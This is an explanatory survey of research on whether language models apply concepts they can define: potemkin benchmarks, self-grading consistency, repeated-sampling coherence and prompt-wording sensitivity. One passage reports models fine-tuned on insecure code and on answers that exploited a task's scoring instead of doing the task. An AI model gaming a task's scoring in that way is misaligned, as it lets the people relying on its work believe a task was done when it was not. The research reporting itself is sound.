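How much the experts disagreed also matters because some of the "correct" answers about psychological biases are open to dispute. In one post, a 19-year-old man complains that his girlfriend hides her phone from him and rarely talks about herself. He worries that she may not like him and that he is not good enough for her. The experts had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people are more selfish or biased than oneself. Readers might disagree about whether the post shows suspicion of the girlfriend's motives or mainly self-doubt.

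A majority vote reduces such disagreement but does not remove it. Suppose that every question has a true answer and that each expert finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three would then be right in about 90% of cases. A model that always found the true answer would be marked wrong on the remaining 10%, and after doubling it would have a potemkin rate of about 0.2. (The 80% is invented, but experts could easily disagree this much about a stranger's state of mind.)

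The labels for the examples and edits that the models produced may be weaker still. Mancoridis and colleagues write that a majority of experts decided whether the generated examples were correct, but according to their appendix, six psychologists each rated the seven models' responses for two biases. That makes 84 ratings for 77 responses, so most responses can have had only one judge.

Without the psychological biases, the models misclassify about 25% of the examples instead of 27.5%, so disputed labels on Reddit posts cannot explain most of the errors. Leaving the biases out makes a much bigger difference for DeepSeek-R1, whose error rate falls from 23.5% to about 15%. R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, the lowest error rate of any model in any field. One would expect a model that writes out its reasoning to have an advantage on questions with definite answers. But R1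 was also joint worst at editing, and Mancoridis and colleagues offer no explanation.

### Results for newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published results for later models on the 32-concept benchmark. Van Duijn and colleagues still cited the original result in October 2026 as an example of the knowing-doing gap within language itself. The potemkin rates were measured on those seven models and may be far too high for current ones.

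A related paper, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), tested how well newer models could judge whether a given answer to a problem is acceptable, and how well they could list all the acceptable answers. On one group of algorithmic problems, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored between 0.93 and 0.96 for judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower for listing, and Opus 0.08 lower. On numerical problems, Opus had the larger gap, at 0.14 compared with 0.04 for GPT-5.1. Both models had a large gap on computer code.

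These results suggest that stronger models can still be much better at one use of their knowledge than at another, although the gap shrinks on easier problems. The results do not show whether the models would misapply a concept they had just defined. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning for this comparison, so the results may understate what the models can do when they write a chain of thought first.

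### Can help bring out the missing ability?

A wrong answer after a correct definition does not show what went wrong inside the model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical article, distinguishes four possibilities: the model may lack the mechanism it needs, have it but not use it, apply it badly, or apply it well but have another process override the result. On this view, such a model may have some real understanding, but with weaker connections between abilities that normally go together in people.

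One way to investigate this failure is to give a model some help and see whether it then succeeds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) did this with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The study separated recognising a person's state of mind from using it to predict what the person will do.

As an invented example, suppose a carton of milk in a shop has gone sour and a customer puts it in a basket. One question, about the customer's state of mind, is whether the customer knows that the milk is sour. Two applied questions are whether the customer will pay for it or complain, and whether paying for it was reasonable. Somebody who realises that the customer does not know should be able to answer the applied questions easily.

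Saxena and colleagues gave questions of these three types, from a benchmark called SimpleToM, to three fairly small models (7 to 20 billion parameters). The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recognised the state of mind in 99.4% of cases but predicted the behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Guessing would have scored 50%, because each question had two options, so the model was regularly choosing the wrong one. Saxena and colleagues noticed that models sometimes predicted behaviour from the facts of the story, including facts that the character did not know.

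They then tried several ways to improve Llama's accuracy on behaviour, which started at 28.9%. A reminder about the character's state of mind raised it to 63.2%, and putting one answered question from a similar scenario in the prompt raised it to 66.0%. Briefly training a small set of added parameters on the answered question raised it to only 37.1% by itself, but to 69.7% together with the reminder. Most of the improvement therefore came from text in the prompt.

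The results on other benchmarks were mixed. On OpenToM, which uses stories with several characters, answered examples raised accuracy on the applied questions from 40.9% to 61.5% for Llama and from 38.0% to 66.5% for Qwen 2.5. But the overall score of the largest model, GPT-oss, fell from 35.6% to 28.9%. The gap was also much smaller on OpenToM than on SimpleToM. On DynToM, where characters' states of mind change over time, the best model answered only 42.2% of questions correctly even when the prompt included a table of those states.

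Better scores with help do not prove that a model already had the ability. An answered question may contain facts that are useful for the next one, or it may show which kind of option tends to be correct. The answered example that improved Llama's predictions of behaviour also lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had learned to reason from the character's point of view, both scores should have risen. Saxena and colleagues leave open how much of the gap reflects a lack of ability, and note that larger models may behave differently.

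Even so, the improvements from reminders are a reason to be cautious about the 32-concept benchmark. The psychologists who judged the Reddit posts had the definition of each bias on the screen. The classification question that Mancoridis and colleagues quote only names the concept, and the model has no access to a definition it gave in answer to an earlier prompt. If they had included the model's own definition in every question, they could have measured how many errors remained.

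## Models that reject their own answers

To mark models' answers on 32 concepts, Mancoridis and colleagues had to hire psychologists, recruit economics students and read hundreds of answers themselves. Measuring whether a model agrees with itself is much easier, because nobody has to know the right answer. A researcher can ask a model a question, show it its own answer in a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is correct.

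### Generator-validator consistency

This kind of test is older than the term "potemkin". In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models accept their own answers. The model is the "generator" when it produces an answer and the "validator" when it judges one. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

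A model that called every answer correct would appear perfectly consistent on the simplest version of the test. Li and colleagues addressed this in two ways. In arithmetic, they asked the model for a correct answer and a deliberately incorrect one, then checked whether it labeled the first correct and the second incorrect. When the task was to make a sentence funnier, they showed the model the original and its own rewrite in random order and asked which was funnier. Guessing would score 50% on either version.

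This table gives the percentage of consistent results in June 2023. Alpaca-30B was a smaller model that anyone could download and train further.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 95.3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting in a style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Changing an equation | 62.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
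| Keeping to a persona | 52.0 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

Alpaca's average includes a sixth task, on harmful questions, where it scored 51.6. GPT-4 was the strongest of these models, but its average was lower than GPT-3.5's because it did little better than guessing on the persona task.

An inconsistent result does not show whether the model's answer or its verdict on that answer was wrong. In one puzzle, the model has to change a single number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total becomes 52. Suppose it offers 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 and then says that this does not equal 52. The verdict is right, since the total is 61. If the researchers had asked for a correct solution, the test would record an inconsistency caused by the wrong answer. If they had asked for an incorrect one, the same answer and verdict would count as consistent.

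Li and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with training. They had Alpaca-30B produce answers and verdicts on them, discarded the pairs that disagreed, and trained the model on the rest. Three rounds raised its average consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. The starting figure is higher than the one in the table because the researchers let the model write a chain of thought on two tasks. Training on all the pairs did not help. Although the method used no answer key, the model's answers improved on five of the six tasks, probably because answers the model also accepts are more likely to be right.

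Even so, while the model was consistent on 97.0% of the equation puzzles after the third round, only 47.5% of its solutions were correct.

### The incoherence score

Mancoridis and colleagues used a similar test to find out why models misapply concepts. If a model had learned that a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables, it would write poems in that pattern and then accept them as haiku, so it would always be wrong without contradicting itself. If it had learned conflicting rules for haiku, it would sometimes reject its own poems.

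The researchers tested nine models: the seven from their benchmark and two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, for a total of 320 texts per model. The researchers then showed the model each of its texts in a new prompt and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of answers that did not match what the model had been trying to write, doubled so that a score of 1 means the model did no better than guessing.

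The overall score was 0.22, meaning 11% of the verdicts did not match. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so almost a third of each model's verdicts did not match. The lowest scores were 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, which correspond to mismatches on about five or six texts out of 320. Without GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average would be 0.11.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models fail to use concepts because their ideas conflict, and not merely because their ideas are wrong. The results for GPT-4o fit this conclusion, but those for the other models support it less. Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the generation tasks in the benchmark but contradicted itself on only 6.5% of its texts in the incoherence test. Either it accepted many of its own wrong examples, which would suggest a consistent misunderstanding, or it wrote much better examples when it had no extra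 conditions to meet. Finding out which would require marking the examples, which the incoherence test was designed to avoid.

Claude shows the opposite pattern, with the fewest mistakes in generating and editing examples but the second-highest incoherence score. Its score for game theory was 1.04, slightly worse than the 1 expected from guessing. But a model that rejected every game would also score 1, because half of the games were meant to be non-examples, so Claude did not necessarily judge them at random.

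Some of the mismatches may also be random variation. A model that judged each of its own texts correctly in nine runs out of ten would have an incoherence score of 0.2, close to the overall average, even though its most common verdict on every text was right.

### Questions that the model writes for itself

The incoherence test works only for concepts that somebody has chosen in advance. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore devised an automated procedure that can start from any benchmark, and applied it to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU:

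1. The model answers a question from the benchmark. If it is wrong, the procedure stops there.
2. If it is right, the model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, reasoning step by step if it likes.
4. It then alters each answer to introduce a subtle error.
5. In separate prompts, it grades the original answers and the altered ones.

A model that understands the concept should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones. Any other verdict counts as evidence of a potemkin. The altered answers are there to catch a model that accepts everything, as in Li and colleagues' arithmetic task.

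The example in the paper is about cousins. A Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about a family reunion, where one guest's father's grandfather and another guest's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the guests were third cousins, but when asked whether this was correct, it said no. (The conference version of the paper labels the model Claude Sonnet 4, which is not among the nine models in the results.)

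The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading. The two brothers had the same parents, who are great-great-grandparents of both guests, and people who share great-great-grandparents are third cousins.

This table shows the results of both tests, with the doubled scores converted back to percentages.

| Model | Incoherence score | Mismatched verdicts | Automated procedure: potemkin rate | Mismatched verdicts |
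|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 0.36 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 33% |
| All nine | 0.22 | 11% | 0.62 | 31% |

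### Is 0.62 a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer must have made a mistake, either by answering wrongly or by misjudging a correct answer, as in the cousins example. If the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, the procedure does not count the mistake. The true number of mistakes should therefore be at least as high as the number of rejections.

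The argument is sound, but it only concerns counting mistakes, and doubling changes what the number means. Let *r* be the share of original answers that a model rejects, and *s* the share of altered answers that it accepts. If the model grades one original and one altered answer per question, as the description implies, the share of mismatched verdicts is (*r* + *s*)/2. Doubling this gives *r* + *s*, so the reported 0.62 is the sum of two error rates.

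Suppose *r* and *s* are both 0.31. Then 31% of the questions are affected if the model always makes both errors on the same questions, and 62% are affected if it never does. Other ways of dividing 0.62 between *r* and *s* also give a result within this range, so the share of questions on which the model contradicts itself is at least 31% and at most 62%.

Even 31% is not a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a mismatch can occur when the model understands the concept. For example, the model may try to introduce an error and fail. Asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, it might answer 13 and then change the answer to 17, which is also prime. If it then accepts 17, the procedure counts a mismatch, though the verdict is right. A model that answered and graded perfectly but failed to introduce an error in 20% of its attempts would have an *s* of 0.20 and a potemkin rate of 0.20. Failed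 alterations are unlikely to explain the whole result, since 62% of all alterations would have to fail.

Ambiguous questions also raise the potemkin rate. Genealogists call your cousin's child your first cousin once removed, but many people say "second cousin". A model that answers in one sense and grades in the other will reject a defensible answer, and it may also accept an altered answer that is right in the other sense. If 10% of the questions were ambiguous, and the model made each error on half of them, they would add 0.05 to *r* and 0.05 to *s*, or 0.10 to the potemkin rate.

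The grading instructions also tell the model to accept an answer only if it is "completely correct", including the reasoning. A model could reject a correct answer because of a careless reasoning step that might have little to do with the concept.

The procedure therefore misses wrong answers that the model accepts, and it counts some mismatches that do not come from misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues write that the models' questions did not seem unrelated to the concepts, but they do not report how many questions were ambiguous or how many alterations failed. People could find out by checking a few hundred of the questions, answers and verdicts. Until they do, 0.62 is best read as a score on a scale where 1 is the result of guessing.

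The keystone is also too weak, because one correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four options does not show that a person understands the concept. They have a 25% chance of guessing it. The mistakes that follow are real, but few would be potemkins under the formal definition.

### Why reasoning models do well on only one of the tests

All three reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than average on the first test, but o1-mini and o3-mini did worse than average on the second. DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model, so they are useful to compare. R1 had a lower incoherence score than V3 (0.04 compared with 0.13) but a higher potemkin rate (0.50 compared with 0.38).

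One likely reason is that the tests differ in difficulty. In the incoherence test, the model chooses its own examples, so it can write an obvious example and an obvious non-example, which are easy to check against the definition with a chain of thought. In the automated procedure, the model has to find an error that it made hard to find. A model that hides errors better sets itself a harder test, which could cancel out any improvement in its grading.

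The models may also differ in how strictly they grade. GPT-4o and Claude had by far the worst incoherence scores but two of the three best results on the automated procedure, while Gemini showed the opposite pattern. A stricter grader would reject more of its own imperfect examples but also catch more subtle errors. This would explain much of the table, but it is only a guess, because Mancoridis and colleagues do not report *r* and *s* separately.

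*The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on how models produce and check factual statements, distinguishes these two errors. A model can reject the true statement that Paris is the capital of France, or accept the false one that London is. How much each error matters depends on the proportion of statements that are false. Suppose o3-mini's rate of 0.66 consisted of *r* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.64 (an invented split). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would misjudge 33% of them. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, it would misjudge about 5% of all answers, but would still accept 64% of the wrong ones.

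*UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that a model that is better at answering is not necessarily better at judging answers. For example, OpenAI's o3 judged answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The gap between the two skills tended to widen in more capable models, although the trend was noisy. A reasoning model could therefore improve greatly at solving problems without improving as much at finding mistakes in solutions.

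### Asking the same question many times

In both of these tests, the model gives each verdict only once. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 20 answers to every question and looked for contradictions among them.

Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers, either because it reads an ambiguous question differently each time or because it has no preference between two options. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions for which neither explanation seemed likely, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They counted two answers as incompatible only if nobody could sincerely hold both. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the 20 answers to each question into groups of compatible positions.

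The 16 ordinary chat models in the study, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, rarely contradicted themselves. All 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

A smaller experiment tested whether irrelevant details in the prompt changed the answers. Each of its 20 questions, almost all factual, had one neutral framing and two that added a cue that should make no difference. For example, when asking whether sugar makes children hyperactive, the user attributed the claim to a pediatrician in one version and to a random blog in another. For each question, the researchers drew 20 answers per framing and gave the judge all 60 in random order, without the cues.

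To separate the effect of the cues from random variation, Graham and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If *G* is the group that the judge puts an answer in, and *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

H(G) = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

This is 0 if all the answers are in one group, and it grows as they spread over more groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat, and two equally common positions give 0.69 nats. If *V* is the framing, the total spread divides into two parts:

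H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G|V)

H(G|V) is the average of the entropies calculated separately for each framing. It measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The remainder, I(G;V), is the extra entropy that appears when the answers to different framings are pooled, so it measures the effect of the cue.

Here are three invented models answering a yes-or-no question. The middle columns give the number of "no" and "yes" answers.

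| Model | Neutral | First cue | Second cue | H(G) | I(G;V) | H(G\|V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| B | 15 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| C | 20 / 0 | 16 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Model A always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but the second cue reverses that answer. Model B's answers vary equally under every framing. Model C's answers vary partly between repeats of the same prompt and partly with the framing. Overall, 80% of its 60 answers are "no", so their total entropy is 0.50 nats. The entropies for its three framings are 0, 0.50 and 0.67 nats, which average 0.39. The cues account for the remaining 0.11 nats.

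Each of the 16 chat models held a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. Their average spread was below 0.08 nats. One of them, GPT-4o, had contradicted itself on 32% of its texts in the incoherence test. The two results are compatible because answering one question repeatedly is a different task from writing an example and then judging it. Many of the questions were also about well-known myths, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories, and the standard answers probably appear many times in the models' training data.

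The study also included models with further training on one narrow kind of text. One had trained on code with hidden security holes, and another on answers that exploited a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Neither kept to one position on any of the 20 questions, and their average spreads were 0.54 and 0.64 nats. When asked 20 times who it was, the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Both models had also become worse at school mathematics, so some of their contradictions may reflect a general loss of ability. But two models trained on politically slanted answers to economics questions were as consistent as the ordinary models when half of their training examples were harmless.

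In models whose answers varied noticeably, H(G|V) was several times larger than I(G;V). Most of the variation was therefore random and would have occurred without the cues. The true effect of the cues may be smaller still, because with only 20 answers per framing, chance differences between the counts add about 0.02 nats to I(G;V) on a question with two positions, even if the cues have no effect.

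Graham and colleagues designed their method to report only glaring contradictions, and they warn that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent. One of the tested models also served as the judge, but a smaller model from the same company, used as a second judge, agreed with it in 92% of cases on whether a set of answers contained a contradiction.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models contradict themselves less. Earlier in 2026, Hägele and colleagues reported that as models grow and reason for longer, random variation accounts for a larger share of their errors. Graham and colleagues object that this measure can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. On a multiple-choice question, the measure is roughly (1 − *p*ₘ)/(1 − *p*₉), where *p*ₘ is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and *p*₉ is the share that give the correct answer. A model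 that is right in eight runs out of nine gets (1/9)/(1/9) = 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right one in the ninth gets (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the same data for three families of models and found that the largest model gave conflicting answers to the same question less often than the smallest. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may make fewer errors of every kind while occasional slips make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

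### Judgements about related concepts

A model can also contradict itself across different questions. Porada (2025), in the doctoral thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example of saying that a person can breathe but a dentist cannot, which is inconsistent because every dentist is a person. Coreference means that two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" often do. Working out what a pronoun refers to often requires judging which interpretation is more plausible, so inconsistent judgements of plausibility can lead to mistakes about pronouns.

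For a thesis, Porada trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to score how plausible simple events are. Porada then compared the model's scores for increasingly general versions of the same event, using a database that arranges words from specific to general. "A bird flies" is more plausible than either "a penguin flies" or "an animal flies", so people would expect the scores to rise to the most suitable level of generality and then fall. In most groups of three neighbouring levels, the middle score should therefore lie between the other two.

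RoBERTa's middle score fell outside the range of the other two about half the time. Random ordering would produce this two-thirds of the time, so the model did only modestly better than chance. The measure is crude because it counts a tiny fluctuation as much as a large one, but some of the differences were large. For example, the model rated a chef knitting clothing as very plausible but a worker knitting a shirt as implausible.

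When Porada gave the model the more general terms as extra input, its scores were no more consistent. Scoring every more general version of an event and taking the highest result worked better. This rule guaranteed consistent scores, since "a dentist breathes" could not score lower than "a person breathes". The scores also matched human judgements better. On one of two sets of events, the chance that a plausible event scored higher than an implausible one rose from 67% to 74%, and on the other it rose from 64% to 67%. At least some of the inconsistencies must therefore have been mistakes. One weakness of the rule is that it also makes a flying penguin score at least as high as a flying bird.

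Porada first published these results in 2021, and RoBERTa is far weaker than current models. According to the thesis, later models such as GPT-3.5 may in some cases agree with the plausibility labels more than people agree with one another. But those results are about accuracy, and a model could score well on separate events and still contradict itself about related ones.

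## The same benchmark question in different words

A benchmark usually puts every question and its answer options into one fixed text template. The designers could have chosen many other templates with the same meaning. If a model's score depends heavily on that choice, a published ranking may reflect the template more than the models. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the choice of template had very large effects on scores. Later studies traced much of the effect to crude marking and unclear prompts, but they also found that some individual answers changed with the wording.

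### Early results on formatting and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks in which a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, but the gap reached 76 points for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In a test with 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

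In one task, a model had to say whether a stereotype in a short passage was about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so with the colons the model must have been choosing wrong labels systematically, perhaps by picking the same rare label for nearly every passage.

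Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with well over a hundred versions of the instruction for 25 of the tasks. One instruction was to write a word that "excludes" a given letter. When they changed "excludes" to "lacks", the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a model from Google, rose from 19% to 81%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a smaller version of the model from 54% to 12%, so neither wording was better for both models. All the scores on this task are multiples of 1/26, presumably because there was one question for each letter of the alphabet, in which case Flan-T5-XL went from 5 correct words to 21.

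The largest swing came from changing a single punctuation mark. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had to choose which of two words rhymed with a third. Its accuracy was 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. Some of this 77-point difference may come from ambiguity in the comma version. For illustration, that version might read, "Which word is a rhyme for 'cat', 'hat' or 'dog'?" A reader could take this as a request for a new word that rhymes with any of the three, and reasonably answer "bat". A colon after "cat" makes it clear that "hat" and "dog" are the options.

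Both studies also used strict marking. For most results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, but they also tried checking whether the reply began with the expected text. A single formatting change altered accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under the first method and 24% under the second, so the marking method alone could double the number of large effects.

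### How marking exaggerates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether the models or the marking caused these swings. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, with each question in 12 templates. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models always picked the most probable next word, which removed nearly all random variation.

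For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers first compared the probabilities of the option labels. One template asks the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a reply naturally starts with "I" and all four labels are unlikely as the first word. Other templates number the options from 1 to 4 or end with "Response:", which can also change the labels' probabilities without changing the model's eventual answer.

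The researchers then let the models write their replies and had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether each reply matched the correct answer. Under the first method, Google's Gemma-2 had scored from 25%, the result of guessing, to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 templates fell from 28 percentage points under that method to 0.5 with the judge.

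Rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and compared every pair of rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For *K* models, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

where *d* is the number of places a model moves between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. With four models, the formula becomes 1 − Σ *d*²/10, so if two neighbours swap places, ρ is 0.8. This table gives the average correlation for the four open models.

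| Benchmark | Comparing probabilities | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

An average of 0.92 would result if 60% of the pairs of rankings were identical and the rest differed by one swap between neighbours. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the judge helped much less. An average of 0.50 still means considerable reordering, since ρ is 0.6 when the top two models swap places and the bottom two do as well. The correlation on GPQA rises to 0.90 when all seven models are included, but this may be because the commercial models are so much better than the open ones that they beat them under almost any template.

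A judge is not always necessary. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the researchers used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The rank correlation was 0.96 whether the program or the judge marked the answers. The artefacts come from marking methods that miss correct answers written in an unexpected form.

Newer models are probably not the main reason for the difference from the early studies. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which dates from the same period. Switching from the older marking to the judge reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy from 14 points to 1.8 and raised its average from 37% to 56%. But they did not re-mark the early experiments, which used different prompts and mostly models without chat training.

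The judge's verdicts could also depend on the wording of its instructions. Three students therefore marked 3,600 of the answers by hand. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's except on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, where the students also disagreed more among themselves. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge made almost no difference.

Other tests have found judges less stable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge marked four models' answers to reading questions under five equivalent instructions. The models' positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between instructions, and one model ranged from first to last. The judge's agreement with human markers was largely unaffected. This could happen if the four models had similar scores, since a few changed verdicts would then be enough to reorder them.

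Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, so it only had to compare meanings. A judge has a harder task when it must choose the better of two answers without seeing a correct one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two judges each did this for ten questions under two equivalent instructions, with 20 trials per question. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the same answer under both instructions on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven.

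### Steady averages and changing answers

The hand-marked answers also contain the best evidence against the conclusion that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artefact. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had the students mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They then counted the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
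|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

At least one template changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions, and on almost half of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues present the 73% with no such change as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but the figure is hard to reconcile with that description. People marked these answers by their meaning, so rigid marking cannot explain the changes.

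On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point, yet its result changed on 14% of the hand-marked questions. Both can be true because changes on individual questions can cancel out, as in this invented example with five questions and four wordings.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
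| 2 | right | right | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| 3 | **wrong** | **wrong** | right | right |
| 4 | right | **wrong** | right | **wrong** |
| 5 | **wrong** | right | **wrong** | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The standard deviation over the four wordings is zero, but the result is the same under every wording for only one question in five.

Suppose a second model always gets questions 1 to 3 right and questions 4 and 5 wrong, so it also scores 60% under every wording. A user who can try several wordings and recognise a correct answer would do better with the model in the table, which gets every question right under at least one wording. A user who needs the answer to be right under every wording would prefer the second model, which achieves this for 60% of the questions, compared with 20% for the model in the table. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes a measure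 that would distinguish the two models, based on the share of wordings under which a model answers each question correctly and how these shares are distributed. The paper also derives a condition under which the two users' criteria rank models in opposite orders.

The 73% is a strict measure, because one exception among 12 templates is enough to break the agreement. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which gives a better idea of what happens when a user switches from one template to another. Let *D* be the probability that a model is right under one randomly chosen template and wrong under another, and let *a* be its overall accuracy. Then

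κ = 1 − *D* / (2*a*(1 − *a*))

The denominator is never more than 0.5. On GPQA, κ was 0.67, so *D* is at most 0.33 × 0.5, or about 16%. Across all six benchmarks, κ was 0.81, so *D* is at most about 9%. Most answers therefore stay the same when the template changes once, even on GPQA.

These figures could understate the effect of wording, because the measure only records whether each answer was right, so a model that gives a different wrong answer each time still counts as consistent. They could also overstate it, because some templates changed more than the wording. Those for MATH contained different worked examples, and some for NarrativeQA asked for the answer in the style of a game show or a detective story. Each benchmark's figure also comes from only fifty questions and one model.

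### Prompts that do not state the task

Many early experiments used prompts that a person would also find unclear. For example, to classify a film review as positive or negative, a researcher might add "All in all, the film was" to the review and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The prompt doesn't include these labels. A model might give a high probability to "great" or "dull", which are sensible continuations, but neither counts towards the score.

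In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. They used three classification datasets (sentiment, news topics and emotions) and four multiple-choice datasets. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each before and after it had been trained to follow instructions.

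On the multiple-choice questions, the spread in accuracy between prompts averaged 20–30% for minimal prompts and 2–3% for clear ones. The minimal prompts also listed the options, but they might end with "Everything points to" instead of asking for a letter. Clear instructions raised average accuracy by only about 3%, so their main effect was to prevent bad results from particular wordings.

The probabilities of the labels help explain the spread. With minimal prompts, they ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³¹. When two labels had such tiny probabilities, a slight rewording could change which was more probable, and therefore the recorded answer, without changing anything a user would see. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between a prompt's average label probability and its accuracy was 0.76. It was weaker for the other two Llama models, at 0.53 and 0.34, because they sometimes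 scored well even when the probabilities were low.

Clear instructions did not always help. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, every model did better with minimal prompts than with clear ones. Pecher and colleagues suspect that a peculiarity of the dataset explains this. A minimal prompt such as "This topic is about" may work well because it leads naturally to labels such as "sports" or "business". Two of the Llama models also did worse with clear prompts on all three classification datasets, mostly before instruction training.

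#### Worked examples

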